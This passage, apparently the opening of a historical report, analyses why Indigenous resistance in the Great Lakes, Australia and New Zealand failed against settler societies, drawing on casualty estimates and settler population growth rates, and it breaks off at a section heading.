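# Why Indigenous armed resistance failed against growing settler societies

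## The four wars and what defeat meant

Between 1763 and the early twentieth century, Indigenous peoples around the Great Lakes of North America, in Australia and in New Zealand fought to keep their land as British colonists and their descendants moved onto it. Four of these conflicts were Pontiac's War (1763–66), the war fought by the Shawnee leader Tecumseh's confederacy (about 1805–13), the Australian frontier wars (from 1788) and the New Zealand Wars (1845–72). Indigenous fighters won many battles and some real concessions, but their peoples still lost control of most of their land in all three regions.

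The Indigenous peoples in these wars fought settler societies. A settler society is a colony whose newcomers come to stay, multiply and govern themselves, not only to trade or rule a local majority. New South Wales became one within a few decades, but British India never did. A frontier war is fighting between Indigenous peoples and settlers, soldiers or police over land that settlers are entering. The stake is sovereignty, a people's power to govern itself and its land without another's permission. Some people have recently taken an interest in this history as a guide to how humans might fare against advanced AI, and the end of the report covers that comparison.

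### Pontiac's War, 1763–66

After France lost its war with Britain in North America, the Peace of Paris of 1763 transferred the French forts around the Great Lakes to the British. The nations who lived there had traded with, married and fought alongside the French for generations, and in their view France had never had the right to give away the land. Jeffery Amherst, the British commander, treated them as conquered peoples. He cut back the gifts that the French had used to maintain their alliances, and he restricted sales of gunpowder, which families needed for hunting.

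On 27 April 1763 Pontiac, a war leader of the Odawa (or Ottawa), urged a council near Detroit to seize the British fort there. He drew on the teaching of Neolin, a Delaware holy man who wanted his people to give up the colonists' goods and habits. The attempt became a siege, and as word spread, Ojibwe, Potawatomi, Delaware, Shawnee, Seneca, Miami and other warriors attacked posts as far away as western Pennsylvania. Church (2015), in *Operational Art in Pontiac's War*, counts eight forts taken and two more, Detroit and Pitt, under siege. He also stresses that each nation fought for its own interests. They all wanted to stop the British taking over the country, and many hoped to bring the French back. Few had yet lost land to settlers, and the historian Gregory Evans Dowd argues that the army's presence and its contempt for them mattered more.

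The war wound down without a decisive battle. In August 1763 a British column fought its way through an ambush to relieve Fort Pitt. According to the American Battlefield Trust's *Pontiac's Rebellion*, Pontiac could not hold his coalition together and left Detroit in late October. Two British expeditions in 1764 pushed the Ohio nations towards talks. Pontiac made peace on 25 July 1766 with Sir William Johnson, the Crown's superintendent of Indian affairs. He ceded no land and handed over no hostages, but the Seneca gave up the portage around Niagara Falls.

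### Tecumseh's confederacy, about 1805–13

After Pontiac, Indigenous nations south of the Great Lakes usually resisted by forming a confederacy, an alliance in which each nation kept its own leaders. In the war of the 1790s, a confederacy led by Little Turtle of the Miami and Blue Jacket of the Shawnee routed two armies of the new United States, killing nearly 700 soldiers on 4 November 1791. General Anthony Wayne defeated the confederacy at Fallen Timbers in 1794.

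Under the Treaty of Greenville, which Wayne negotiated, the United States took southern and eastern Ohio, and the land beyond a set line was to stay in Native hands. Settlers kept pressing against that line. In April 1805 a Shawnee man fell into a trance and woke with a message from the Master of Life that American power would fall if Native people gave up whiskey and American merchandise. He took the name Tenskwatawa and became known as the Prophet. His brother Tecumseh turned the religious movement into a political one. According to *Tecumseh's War* in American Indian magazine, he argued that all the nations owned the land beyond the Greenville line in common, so none could sell any of it without the others' consent. He wanted to build a large confederacy that could hold the line against the United States.

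Prophetstown, the brothers' town on the Wabash River, drew nearly 3,000 people. In 1811, while Tecumseh was seeking allies in the south, William Henry Harrison, governor of Indiana Territory, marched about a thousand troops to its edge. The Prophet attacked before dawn. The Battle of Tippecanoe was close to a draw, but the town's defenders lost heart and left, and Harrison burned the town and its food stores.

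Tecumseh was still rebuilding his confederacy when the United States declared war on Britain in June 1812. He joined the British in Upper Canada and helped them capture Detroit that summer. A year later Harrison retook it and followed the retreating British across the border. On 5 October 1813, near Moraviantown, the British general ordered his men to withdraw. Tecumseh refused to go and was killed, and the confederacy broke up after his death.

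### The Australian frontier wars, 1788 to the early twentieth century

The war in Australia had no declaration, no single front and no peace treaty. The First Fleet landed British convicts and their guards at Sydney Cove in January 1788, and by May five convicts had been killed. The fighting then followed the edge of settlement: the farms around Sydney in the 1790s, the Bathurst plains under martial law in 1824, Van Diemen's Land (now Tasmania) in the Black War of the later 1820s, the Swan River colony in the west in the 1830s, Queensland for the rest of the century, and finally the centre and far north.

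More than 150 separate Aboriginal nations, clans and groups took part. Each fought for its own country, usually after farms and livestock had cut it off from food and water. None fought to conquer territory, which would have made little sense to people whose spiritual ties were to one place. In a review for the Australian War Memorial of John Connor's history of the fighting up to 1838, Manera describes the clashes as sporadic, rarely coordinated and less intense than Britain's wars with the Zulu or the Māori, but still accepts the word "warfare" for them.

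Around 1838, settlers and police took over the fighting from British soldiers. The most destructive police were the Native Police, mounted units of Aboriginal troopers under white officers. Colonial governments sent these units against other Aboriginal groups. In *Queensland Frontier Wars*, an essay for the Queensland State Archives, Richards traces the northern force to 1848, after sustained and successful Aboriginal resistance on the Condamine and McIntyre rivers. A detachment had six or eight troopers and one officer. Officials called its work "dispersal", a word that usually meant killing.

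Australia's frontier wars have no agreed end date. Pascoe (2024), in *Colonial Frontier Massacres in Australia, 1788-1930*, dates them into the 1920s, while others extend them to 1934. In 1928 a party under Mounted Constable George Murray shot more than 60 Anmatyerre, Kaytetye and Warlpiri people around Coniston in the Northern Territory. Booth, in *What are the Frontier Wars?*, lists this massacre among the last mass killings.

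### The New Zealand Wars, 1845–72

In 1840 Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The Crown took the treaty as a cession of sovereignty, while many Māori expected a partnership in which chiefs kept their authority. NZHistory's *New Zealand's 19th-century wars* identifies that dispute as a central cause of the fighting, together with settlers' growing demand for land and Māori reluctance to sell it.

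DigitalNZ's *Images relating to the New Zealand Wars* divides the wars into three phases. From 1845 to 1847, when Māori were still the majority, government troops fought Ngāpuhi in the Bay of Islands and other tribes near Wellington and Whanganui. The largest campaigns followed a decade of peace and were fought from 1860 to 1864 between the British Empire and the Kīngitanga, the Māori King movement. Several tribes had founded the movement in 1858 to unite and to hold their land. War broke out in Taranaki over a disputed land purchase at Waitara, and in July 1863 Governor George Grey invaded the Waikato, the King's home district. Māori often fought from pā, fortified positions that they rebuilt in the nineteenth century with trenches and shelters to protect against guns.

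From 1864 to 1872 colonial troops took over most of the fighting from the British army. They fought the followers of Māori prophets, with help from kūpapa, Māori who sided with the Crown for their own reasons, often an old grievance against a neighbouring tribe.

The fighting ended in 1872 without a general surrender. King Tāwhiao had withdrawn south with his people after the invasion and stayed out of the government's reach. On 11 July 1881 he rode into the township of Alexandra with more than five hundred followers, many of them armed, and laid his gun at the feet of the government's officer, Major William Mair. James Cowan's history, *The New Zealand Wars*, treats this as the final assurance of peace in Waikato.

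### How many died

Armies counted their own dead with some care but made little effort to count their enemies'. In Pontiac's War, about 400 British soldiers died in action, and perhaps 50 more were captured and killed. One common estimate is that about 450 colonists were killed. Another is that 2,000 were "killed or captured", which later writers sometimes shortened to 2,000 killed. The 2,000 figure comes from Johnson's deputy, George Croghan, and Dowd dismisses it as a wild guess Croghan made while in London. At least 200 warriors died in battle. Nobody recorded how many other Indigenous people died, and historians doubt that the attempt at Fort Pitt to spread smallpox with blankets had much effect. On the recorded figures, the British side lost more people than the nations it was fighting.

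American Indian magazine gives no total for Tecumseh's war. Any total would be partly arbitrary, because from June 1812 the confederacy's fighting merged with the war between Britain and the United States.

Most writers on the New Zealand death toll start from Cowan's *The New Zealand Wars*. O'Malley's book of the same title (2019) reports Cowan's best guess as 2,000 "hostile" and 250 "friendly" Māori killed, against 560 British and colonial troops, a ratio of about four to one. O'Malley thinks the British and colonial figures are reasonably accurate but the Māori ones are only estimates, since the British counted the bodies they found and Māori carried away their dead when they could. Cowan also warned that many of his Māori figures were probably too low. NZHistory gives 3,000 "casualties" for the wars as a whole, which is close to Cowan's total for deaths alone.

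Deaths were also spread unevenly among the tribes, which national totals don't show. Some tribes saw no fighting. About 1,500 Māori lived in the district of Tūranga, now Gisborne, in 1860, and around 240 of their men died in battle with Crown forces between 1865 and 1869. That was 16 per cent of the district's Māori population and 43 per cent of the adult men. O'Malley points out that the First World War, by comparison, killed 1.7 per cent of New Zealanders.

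The number of deaths in Australia is far harder to estimate. Estimates differ by tens of thousands, in part because they cover different things. The historians Raymond Evans and Robert Ørsted-Jensen studied only the colony of Queensland. A University of Newcastle team under the historian Lyndall Ryan counted only massacres, in which about half a dozen or more people died at once, and Pascoe explains that the team left out cases without enough evidence.

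| Estimate | Coverage | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander deaths | Settler deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older figure, in Booth | All Australia | about 20,000 | 2,000–2,500 |
| Henry Reynolds (2013), in Booth | All Australia | about 30,000 | about 5,000 |
| Evans and Ørsted-Jensen, in The Conversation | Queensland only | over 65,000 | – |
| University of Newcastle | Massacres only, 1788–1930 | more than 10,000, in at least 414 massacres | a few hundred at most |

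The last cell is based on the University of Newcastle's *True extent of colonial frontier massacres revealed*, which reports that around 97 per cent of the people who died in these massacres were Indigenous.

The Queensland figure deserves close attention because it alone exceeds the older totals for the whole continent. In *'I Cannot Say the Numbers that Were Killed'*, Evans and Ørsted–Jensen (2014) estimated the deaths rather than adding up known killings. They used the number of Native Police camps, how long each stayed open, how often patrols went out, how often a patrol clashed with Aboriginal people, and how many died in clashes where somebody reported a body count. From these they calculated how many people the police killed over half a century, and then used that result to calculate a total that includes killings by settlers.

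An estimate of this kind depends on its assumed averages. If the true number of deaths per clash was half the assumed number, the police share of the total would fall by half. Clashes with a recorded body count may have been bloodier than the rest, which would make the estimate too high. But officers also had reason to keep killings out of the records, which could make it too low. When one detachment killed a number of people near Rockhampton in the 1860s, the officer's superiors regretted, in a letter that Richards quotes, that the troopers "did not do so quietly". Families later removed records or had them closed, and station hands who rode out in private posses seldom wrote anything down. Evans (2023), in *Samuel Griffith and Queensland's 'War of Extermination'*, thinks the Native Police probably killed more people than the settlers did, but the evidence for the settlers' share is the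 thinnest.

Archaeology is unlikely to settle the matter. Pagels (2024) explains that the killings took place at isolated spots over vast areas, the sites are hard to find, and bones alone rarely show how someone died. Counts differ even for settler deaths, which newspapers reported. Richards says twenty Europeans died in the 1857 attack on Hornet Bank station, while Booth says eleven.

Reynolds, whose own estimates were much lower, has written that the Queensland calculation must "be taken very seriously indeed". The massacre count gives a minimum of 10,000 deaths for the continent, and the true figure must be well above that, because smaller killings were common and happened before and after most massacres. Ryan, in the University of Newcastle's *New evidence reveals Aboriginal massacres committed on extensive scale* (2022), says that more massacres took place after 1860 than before, which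 fits a heavy toll in Queensland. It is safe to say that tens of thousands of people died violently, more of them in Queensland than in any other colony. Nobody can yet show whether the Queensland total was 65,000 or half that. Even the older national estimates put the ratio at six or more Aboriginal deaths for every settler death. None of these figures include deaths from disease and hunger, which killed a great many more.

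### Three meanings of failure

Indigenous resistance failed in all four wars in the sense that Indigenous peoples lost sovereignty and land. "Failed" can also mean that their fighters lost their battles or won no concessions, but neither is true of all four wars.

Pontiac's allies captured most of the British posts they attacked, and scholars now usually call his war a stalemate because the nations could not drive out the British and the British could not conquer them. Tecumseh's warriors shared in the capture of Detroit. In New Zealand, Māori resistance was effective until numbers overwhelmed it, and the Crown succeeded only narrowly in the Waikato, according to *Remoter Australasia 1861–1890* (2013), a chapter in *A Concise History of New Zealand* that relies on the historian James Belich. O'Malley agrees that the government never got the total victory it hoped for in the Waikato.

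Australia fits this picture less well. The military historian Jeffrey Grey judged that Aboriginal people never posed a serious military threat, however much the settlers feared them. But in 1875 a Queensland commission, which the government had set up to improve the condition of Aboriginal people, defended the Native Police by saying that "without an armed force the frontier settlement could not be maintained". Both judgments can be right, because no Aboriginal group could have endangered Sydney or Brisbane, but quite a few could force settlers to abandon a district's sheep stations for a time. The colony had to pay for a standing force to prevent this.

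More surprisingly, the Indigenous nations also won concessions. As a result of Pontiac's War, Britain dropped Amherst's policies and went back to dealing with the nations as allies, much as the French had. It also rushed to issue the Royal Proclamation of 1763, which barred colonists from land west of the Appalachians. Even the defeat at Fallen Timbers led to a treaty line meant to bind the United States as well as the nations.

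The Crown's longest-lasting concession was an informal one. After the invasion of the Waikato, the Ngāti Maniapoto tribe and its allies declared an aukati, a boundary that outsiders could not cross without permission. It ran along the Pūniu river, according to *King Country region* in Te Ara, the national online encyclopedia. Behind it they sheltered the exiled King from 1864 to the early 1880s. Te Ara calls the area largely off-limits to Europeans and the government, and an older entry says the King ruled there as an independent monarch and strangers entered at their own risk. A research report for the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, even calls the district a "state", though in quotation marks. The boundary was still in place a decade after the wars had supposedly ended in the Crown's favour. Through the 1870s the government tried to gain entry by persuasion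 rather than invasion.

The United States never accepted Tecumseh's principle that land belonged to all Indigenous nations in common. Aboriginal Australians fared worst, because no colonial government ended the fighting with a treaty and officials rarely acknowledged that there was anyone to negotiate one with. Governor Bowen of Queensland told London in 1863 that Aboriginal people had no hereditary chiefs or settled form of government.

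Indigenous peoples lost sovereignty and land in every case, often well after the fighting had stopped. The clearest example is New Zealand's King Country. In 1882 Ngāti Maniapoto agreed to let surveyors in to prepare for a railway, and in December 1883 their leaders settled the outer boundary of their land with the government's chief surveyor. They had asked the Crown to recognise their mana whakahaere, their right to run their own territory, but the Crown refused. Waatea News' *Main trunk railway land grab exposed* (2018) reports that the Waitangi Tribunal later found the Crown had seriously breached the Treaty in the way it undermined their self-government. Through the railway and the survey, the government gained the control that its army had not won. Across the country, Māori owned half as much land in 1891 as in 1860, and the Parliament that now governed them had four Māori members and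 seventy-two Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent).

South of the Great Lakes, the country that Tecumseh had tried to hold became the states of Ohio, Indiana, Illinois, Michigan and Wisconsin. In Australia, settler governments came to rule the whole continent. Defeat did not mean that the peoples themselves disappeared. Andy Warrior, a former cultural preservation director of the Absentee Shawnee, told American Indian magazine that the Shawnees did not die the day Tecumseh died.

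The defeat that needs explaining is therefore the loss of sovereignty and land. It is more puzzling than a lost battle because the losers had so often made their enemies stop, bargain or stay out, but could not make these successes last.

### The causes on offer

Historians have proposed several explanations, most of which point to an asymmetry, a lasting difference between two sides in some resource of war. One is settler numbers. Births and immigration increased the settler population so fast that an Indigenous people who held their own in one decade faced a much larger opponent in the next. Another is firepower, since soldiers and police had artillery and, in the later wars, repeating and breech-loading rifles. A third is logistics, which covers feeding, arming, moving and medically treating a fighting force. Colonial governments could keep paid men in the field, while Indigenous fighters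 also had to hunt, plant and harvest for their families. Many accounts emphasize disunity, with some nations, tribes or clans fighting while others stayed neutral or joined the settlers. The last explanation is the loss of an outside power, a state that supplied or fought beside one side in a frontier war and could withdraw its support, as France did before Pontiac's War and Britain did after Tecumseh's.

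## How fast settler populations grew

Settler numbers are the easiest of these causes to measure because colonial governments counted settlers often. The counts show how much the balance between settler and Indigenous populations could change during one leader's career.

### Doubling times

A population growing at a steady rate follows the formula N(t) = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting population, r is the yearly growth rate, t is the time in years and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ r, or about 0.693 ÷ r. At 3 per cent a year a population doubles in 23 years, and at 16 per cent it doubles in a little over four. The growth rate between two censuses is r = ln(later count ÷ earlier count) ÷ years between them.

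In Ohio, census takers counted 45,365 people in 1800 and 230,760 in 1810, according to a table from the Ohio Auditor of State. They left out Native people who lived under their own governments. The population grew at a continuous rate of about 16.3 per cent a year (17.7 per cent compounded annually), doubling every 4.3 years. By 1820 it had reached 581,434. The continuous rate had fallen to 9.2 per cent, but Ohio gained almost twice as many people in that decade as in the one before.

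This growth all came after Pontiac's time. Hardly any colonists lived north of the Ohio River in 1763, and *State of Ohio*, an entry in Haskel and Smith's 1843 gazetteer, puts the number of settlers there at only 3,000 in 1790. Macmillan's *Tecumseh and Tippecanoe*, a textbook chapter, estimates that by Tecumseh's time, in 1810, about 270,000 settlers lived in Ohio, Indiana, Illinois and Michigan, along with probably 70,000 Indigenous people. If the Indigenous population was about the same in 1800, Ohio's settlers alone overtook it around 1803, so the nations were already a minority in the region when Tenskwatawa had his vision in 1805. By then Ohio was gaining about as many settlers every two months as Prophetstown later drew in total.

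War slowed this growth but did not stop it. An 1817 *Emigrant's Guide* put Ohio's population at 322,790 in 1815, which implies growth of 6.7 per cent a year since 1810. That estimate is probably low, because reaching the 1820 count from there would have required growth of nearly 12 per cent a year.

In New Zealand, the settler and Māori populations became equal in size in about 1858. There were 59,413 settlers that December, according to Te Ara's *Population* (2009). The first official Māori census, finished a few months earlier by the colonial official Fenton, counted 56,049 Māori. (Te Ara's table prints 56,409, but its figure for the later decline is consistent only with 56,049.) O'Malley notes that demographers add about 3,000 for people the census missed, which makes the two populations almost exactly equal. By 1874 there were 297,654 settlers and 47,330 Māori, more than six to one.

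Settler numbers grew fastest during the fighting, nearly tripling between 1858 and 1864, the years of the Taranaki and Waikato campaigns. The war itself brought in some of the newcomers. The 1864 settler count in the New Zealand Gazette's *Census Statistics Table* includes 6,382 people classed as Colonial Defence Force or as military settlers, men who enlisted in return for land.

Wikiwand's *Demographics of Australia* lists the settler population at ten-year intervals, from 859 in 1788 to 332,328 in 1848. On average, it doubled about every seven years. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Historical population methodology* explains that figures this old come from colonial censuses and official returns. The totals are a poor guide to settler numbers in any one district, because most settlers lived well behind the frontier and the first to reach a new place might be a handful of men with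 sheep.

| Settlers in | Period | At the start | At the end | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 1800–10 | 45,365 | 230,760 | 16.3% | 4.3 years |
| Ohio | 1810–20 | 230,760 | 581,434 | 9.2% | 7.5 years |
| Ohio | 1820–30 | 581,434 | 937,903 | 4.8% | 14.5 years |
| New Zealand | 1851–58 | 26,707 | 59,413 | 11.4% | 6.1 years |
| New Zealand | 1858–64 | 59,413 | 171,009 | 17.6% | 3.9 years |
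| New Zealand | 1864–74 | 171,009 | 297,654 | 6.0% | 11.6 years |
| Australia | 1828–38 | 58,197 | 151,868 | 9.6% | 7.2 years |
| Australia | 1838–48 | 151,868 | 332,328 | 7.8% | 8.9 years |
| Australia | 1848–58 | 332,328 | 1,050,828 | 11.5% | 6.0 years |
| Australia | 1858–68 | 1,050,828 | 1,539,552 | 3.8% | 18.1 years |

### Births, migration and booms

Births alone could not have produced most of these rates. Natural increase, the surplus of births over deaths, was near 3 per cent a year in the British American colonies, extraordinarily high for the time. New Zealand's settlers came close to that at their peak in 1876–80, when births exceeded deaths by 29.4 per thousand people a year. At such rates a population doubles in about 23 years.

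Migrants and their children accounted for most of the growth. Without migration, Ohio's 45,365 people in 1800 would have increased to about 61,000 by 1810, growing at 3 per cent a year. The other 170,000 people there in 1810 had moved in since 1800 or were the children of people who had. The same calculation for New Zealand gives about 71,000 settlers in 1864, but there were actually 171,009.

The discovery of gold in 1861 drew many settlers to New Zealand. In the 1870s the colonial treasurer, Julius Vogel, borrowed heavily for public works and paid for migrants' passages. In 1874 alone New Zealand gained 38,106 people by migration, equal to four-fifths of the Māori population, and most of them came with government help. Māori and the Great Lakes nations could gather allies from their neighbours, but they had no overseas population to draw on.

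Settlers became the majority through migration, and births made that majority permanent. By 1874, 41 per cent of New Zealand's settlers had been born there, according to Wikiwand's *1874 New Zealand census*. In the late 1880s, a depression almost ended the gains from migration, but the settler population still grew by 1.6 per cent a year.

Historians disagree about why so many people moved at once. James Belich offered an ambitious answer in *Replenishing the Earth* (2009), a history of English-speaking settlement from Ohio to Otago. Etherington, in "Great swarm of bees" (*Australian Book Review*), credits Belich with treating settlement as one movement, whose parts national histories had told separately. Eric Richards (2010), a historian of emigration, explains Belich's argument in a long and partly hostile review.

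Belich holds that emigration changed in character after about 1815. Transport improved, and a flood of promotional writing persuaded ordinary people that they could better themselves by moving overseas or out west. A newly opened region would then boom for fifteen to twenty years. During the boom, settlers lived mainly off growth itself, by building towns, speculating, and selling goods and services to one another and to the next arrivals. In Belich's view, exports did not cause the boom but rescued the region's economy after it collapsed. The region sold bulk goods such as wool or beef to Britain or the big American cities, and became more dependent on those markets again.

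Eric Richards finds the stop-and-start pattern convincing but doubts Belich's explanation. The claim that growth causes growth sounds to him like a tautology. He points out that new settlements always have to import tools and build ports before they have anything to sell, so a lack of early exports does not show that the settlers weren't hoping for them. Many settlements that never found an export failed. He also thinks Belich neglects where the migrants came from. Mass emigration took off just as Britain's population was growing fastest, and Richards considers it impossible that the two were unconnected.

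The dispute bears on whether Indigenous fighters could have slowed immigration. If settlers came for wool or gold, attacks that made a district unprofitable might have deterred others from coming. If a boom sustained itself, ruined farms would have mattered less than confidence in Melbourne or London. The census figures support Belich's claim that growth came in bursts. New Zealand's yearly growth fell from over 20 per cent in the early 1860s to about 5 per cent by 1870, then rose back above 8 per cent. The figures don't settle what caused the bursts. In Belich's favour, New Zealand's settler population was already growing by 11 per cent a year before anyone found much gold, but the gold discovery then pushed growth higher, as his critics would expect.

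### Why Indigenous populations fell

The ratio of settlers to Indigenous people also rose because Indigenous numbers were falling. In New Zealand, the settler population grew fivefold between 1858 and 1874, while the Māori population fell by 16 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, settler growth accounts for about nine-tenths of the change in the ratio and Māori decline for the rest.

Much of the Māori decline had come earlier, though nobody knows exactly how much. Chapple explains in *From Missionary Counts to the First Official Māori Census of 1858* that missionaries asked each tribe for its number of fighting men, usually in hundreds or thousands, and multiplied by three to include women and children. Their totals between 1834 and 1845 ranged from 106,000 to 120,000, and most covered only the North Island. Chapple thinks these figures are good enough to show a fall by 1858 but too rough to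 measure it. The decline is clearer in one local estimate, in which the Māori population of Tūranga fell from 2,400 in 1847 to 1,500 in 1860, before the wars reached the district and killed many of its men.

Infectious disease was the largest cause of Māori population decline. Typhoid, measles, influenza and tuberculosis spread among people with no earlier exposure to them, and mourners who gathered for the dead carried typhoid home to their villages. In Taranaki in 1891, an official thought that no more than one Māori child in three would live to adulthood. Births were probably low too, because there were fewer women than men. Fenton counted 31,667 Māori males and only 24,303 females.

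Both war and disease reduced the Māori population in the nineteenth century. Deaths in battle were a major cause of decline in the Musket Wars, which Māori tribes fought against each other after acquiring firearms early in the century. The later wars against the Crown killed about 2,250 Māori by Cowan's count, equal to a quarter of the net fall in population between 1858 and 1874. Many Victorians concluded that Indigenous peoples were bound to die out on contact with Europeans. This belief, which NZHistory's *Māori and European population numbers, 1838–1901* calls the "Fatal Impact" theory, made the decline look like nobody's fault.

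The timing is also evidence against disease as the only cause. The Māori population kept falling for a generation after the wars, to 42,113 in 1896, then rose at every census from 1901, although the same diseases were still present. newzealandwars.co.nz's *Māori Population Decline* attributes much of the post-war fall to governments that pursued punitive policies when they could have protected Māori communities. Observers at the time often reported that tribes living far from Europeans were healthier and had more children, but this could be because those tribes kept more of their land or because they were exposed to fewer infections. Hunger, crowding and displacement probably did most of their damage by making infections deadlier and families smaller, so no one can divide the deaths neatly between disease and colonisation.

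There is no comparable series for the Great Lakes nations. In the best-known episode of disease in their wars, the British tried to spread it.

### Smallpox at Fort Pitt

On 24 June 1763, with Fort Pitt under threat, people in the fort gave Delaware visitors two blankets and a handkerchief from its smallpox hospital. William Trent, a trader there, wrote in his journal, "I hope it will have the desired effect" (quoted in the National Library of Medicine's *1763–64*). Fenn records in *Pox Americana* that Trent's firm billed the Crown and that General Thomas Gage, Amherst's successor, approved the repayment. *BW before 1914*, a survey, accepts this as the only convincingly documented attempt at biological warfare before the First World War.

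Amherst's responsibility is less clear. He urged his subordinate Henry Bouquet to spread smallpox among the besiegers, but the surviving letters date from July, after the blankets had been handed over. The historian Elizabeth Fenn thinks it conceivable that the men at the fort acted on an earlier message from Amherst, now lost.

It is much easier to show that the British meant to spread smallpox with the blankets than that they succeeded. Smallpox struck the Ohio nations in 1763 and 1764, and Fenn notes that the outbreak closely coincided with the gift. But John M'Cullough, a fifteen-year-old captive among them, reported that the disease took hold after warriors attacked some sick settlers on the Juniata River in Pennsylvania. Fenn acknowledges that some scholars argue people around the fort were ill before they received the blankets, and she calls the evidence against the British only "suggestive."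 Two other historians are more doubtful in Kiger's article for History.com. Paul Kelton points out that smallpox was already circulating in the area and could have arrived by other routes, and Philip Ranlet believes the infection on the blankets was too old to pass on.

Fenn's caution seems right, since an outbreak with several possible sources can't be traced to one of them after 260 years. The blankets did not lift the siege in any case, and in August the warriors were still strong enough to ambush the column marching to relieve the fort.

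### Australia before 1788

Smallpox reached the Aboriginal people around Sydney in 1789, about fifteen months after the First Fleet landed. Historians long debated whether the colonists brought it or it spread overland from the north coast, which fishermen from Makassar, in present-day Indonesia, visited each year. A team led by Cody Nitschke modelled both routes. Even with generous assumptions about how far people travelled, smallpox that started in the north was extremely unlikely to have reached Sydney, according to James Cook University's *Modelling reveals Sydney's 1789 smallpox outbreak killed as many as 220,000*. The epidemic probably stayed in the south-east, along the coast and the big rivers. If six in ten infected people died, it killed between 40,000 and 220,000 people.

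Live Science's *British vial of smallpox scabs triggered the devastating 1789 outbreak* quotes two historians outside the team, Henry Reynolds and Ann McGrath, who agree that the northern theory fails. The team is still partly guessing how the virus survived the voyage. The records mention no smallpox on the ships, so the team suspects dried scabs, which surgeons carried for inoculation and might have picked up in Rio de Janeiro or Cape Town. Some Dharawal families, whose ancestors lived around Sydney, suspect that colonists released the virus deliberately. The researchers found no written record of such a plan, and Smithsonian magazine's *Smallpox Scabs That British Doctors Used to Inoculate Patients* reports their view that the model can't show whether anyone released it deliberately.

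Calculating what share of the population died requires knowing its original size. In the 1930s, after more than a century of losses, the anthropologist Alfred Radcliffe-Brown suggested a minimum of 250,000 to 300,000. Later estimates were higher. The Australian Bureau of Statistics cites one minimum of 315,000, archaeological finds that suggest the land could have supported 750,000, and other estimates above a million. The figure also became political. A 2005 essay in Australian Book Review observed that the right favoured about 500,000 while the left talked of millions.

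Archaeologists and modellers have since moved towards the higher numbers. The University of Wollongong's *The First Australians grew to a population of millions* describes one study that found the continent could have supported more than 3 million people. In September 2026 a team led by Alan Williams combined five methods, including computer models, genetic reconstructions and radiocarbon records. Their median estimate was 2.22 million, according to *Australia's Indigenous Population Was 7 Times Larger Than Estimated, Study Finds* (Dockrill, 2026). The team is confident only that the population was more than a million, and thinks it may have been over five million. By 1861 about 185,000 people were left. Xinhua's *Study finds pre-European Indigenous Australian population much larger* (2026) puts the loss at 93 per cent within eighty years.

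The team estimates that about 2 million additional people died (range 700,000 to 4.2 million), mainly from disease. The estimate comes from comparing the population before and after, so any error in the starting figure affects it, and some of the people counted as dead may never have been born. Recorded events explain only a small part of the total. Even the highest estimate for the 1789 epidemic is about a tenth of it, and settlers and police killed tens of thousands of people, which adds a few per cent. Later epidemics, hunger and lost births would have to account for the rest, and researchers have hardly begun to measure them.

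The new estimate only slightly changes the date when settlers became the majority, but it does change the explanation. If Indigenous numbers fell at a steady rate from 2.22 million in 1788 to 185,000 in 1861, they dropped below the settler total in about 1847, the same year that Dockrill reports. If they started at 300,000, this happened in about 1842. A starting population seven times larger delays the settler majority by only five years because both calculations end with the same number of survivors. Settler growth accounts for almost all of the reversal under the old figure, while Indigenous deaths account for about a quarter of it under the new one.

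### What numbers do in war

A larger population doesn't win battles by itself. The two sides had roughly equal numbers when Little Turtle and Blue Jacket's confederacy destroyed General Arthur St Clair's army near the Wabash River in November 1791. Ohio's few thousand settlers could never have replaced that army, but the United States drew on a population of 3.9 million, as counted in its first census in 1790, and had another army in the field under Wayne within three years.

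If each side had lost 700 fighters, about as many as St Clair lost, the United States would have lost one person in 5,600. The nations of the region would have lost one in 100, assuming they numbered about 70,000, as they did in 1810. Their loss as a share of population would have been 56 times as large, because the United States had 56 times as many people.

The two sides were even more unequal in how quickly they could replace their losses. Free white men and boys of sixteen and over, the main source of recruits, made up about a fifth of the American population. At 3 per cent growth a year, that group gained 700 members in under eleven days. The missionaries' rule of thumb for Māori, one fighting man for every three people, would give the Great Lakes nations about 23,000 fighters. Even at a generous 1 per cent growth a year, they would have needed three years to replace 700.

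The warriors' real losses in 1791 were far smaller, with the lowest estimate at 21 dead. But that is still one in 3,300 of the nations' 70,000 people. On these figures, they lost a larger share of their people in their greatest victory than the United States did in its worst defeat by Native forces. To lose a smaller share than the United States, they would have had to kill more than 56 soldiers for each warrior they lost, and to keep doing so.

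Population growth limits how many lost soldiers a country can replace, but its government still has to decide whether to replace them. St Clair had lost most of the United States' small regular army, and Congress had to vote the money for a new one. A government less willing to pay might have accepted the Ohio River as a border.

In New Zealand, Māori deaths were about twelve times as high as British and colonial deaths relative to population, based on Cowan's death tolls, the Māori population of 1858 and the settler population of 1864. This understates the gap, because many of the 560 British and colonial dead belonged to British regiments, whose replacements came from overseas. The settler population grew by 560 people every eight or nine days in the early 1860s. Māori had no immigration to replace their dead, and their losses were concentrated in particular communities. At least 71 people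 died in the week-long battle of Waerenga-a-Hika in November 1865, nearly 5 per cent of all the Māori in Tūranga.

Because their population grew so fast, settlers also gained an advantage over time even when nobody was fighting. While the aukati kept the government out of the King Country, New Zealand's settler population grew from 171,009 in 1864 to 487,889 in 1881. By the time Tāwhiao laid down his gun in July 1881, settlers outnumbered Māori by more than ten to one.

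## How settlement turned into lost land

For population growth to move a boundary, settlers had to occupy the land and their government had to make the occupation legal. In all three regions this happened between wars as well as during them.

### From trespass to a new boundary

The process usually began with squatters, settlers who moved onto land without legal title. They cleared woods, shot game and let their animals graze where Indigenous people hunted or gardened. Indigenous people lost food, and some of them killed or drove off the livestock. Eventually someone was killed, and the victim's relatives or neighbours took revenge, often on people who had no part in the killing. The squatters then asked for soldiers. Officials who had forbidden them to settle there usually defended them rather than leave them to be attacked. Afterwards a treaty, a sale or a confiscation moved the boundary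 to include the new farms, and more squatters settled beyond it.

Officials could see this happening. *Violence between Frontiersmen and American Indians in the Southwest*, from the Papers of the War Department, describes how the department, which handled relations with Native nations, had to weigh complaints from both sides. Some settlers started the violence by entering Native land illegally, but in other cases warriors attacked legal settlements.

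### The Ohio country, 1763–1809

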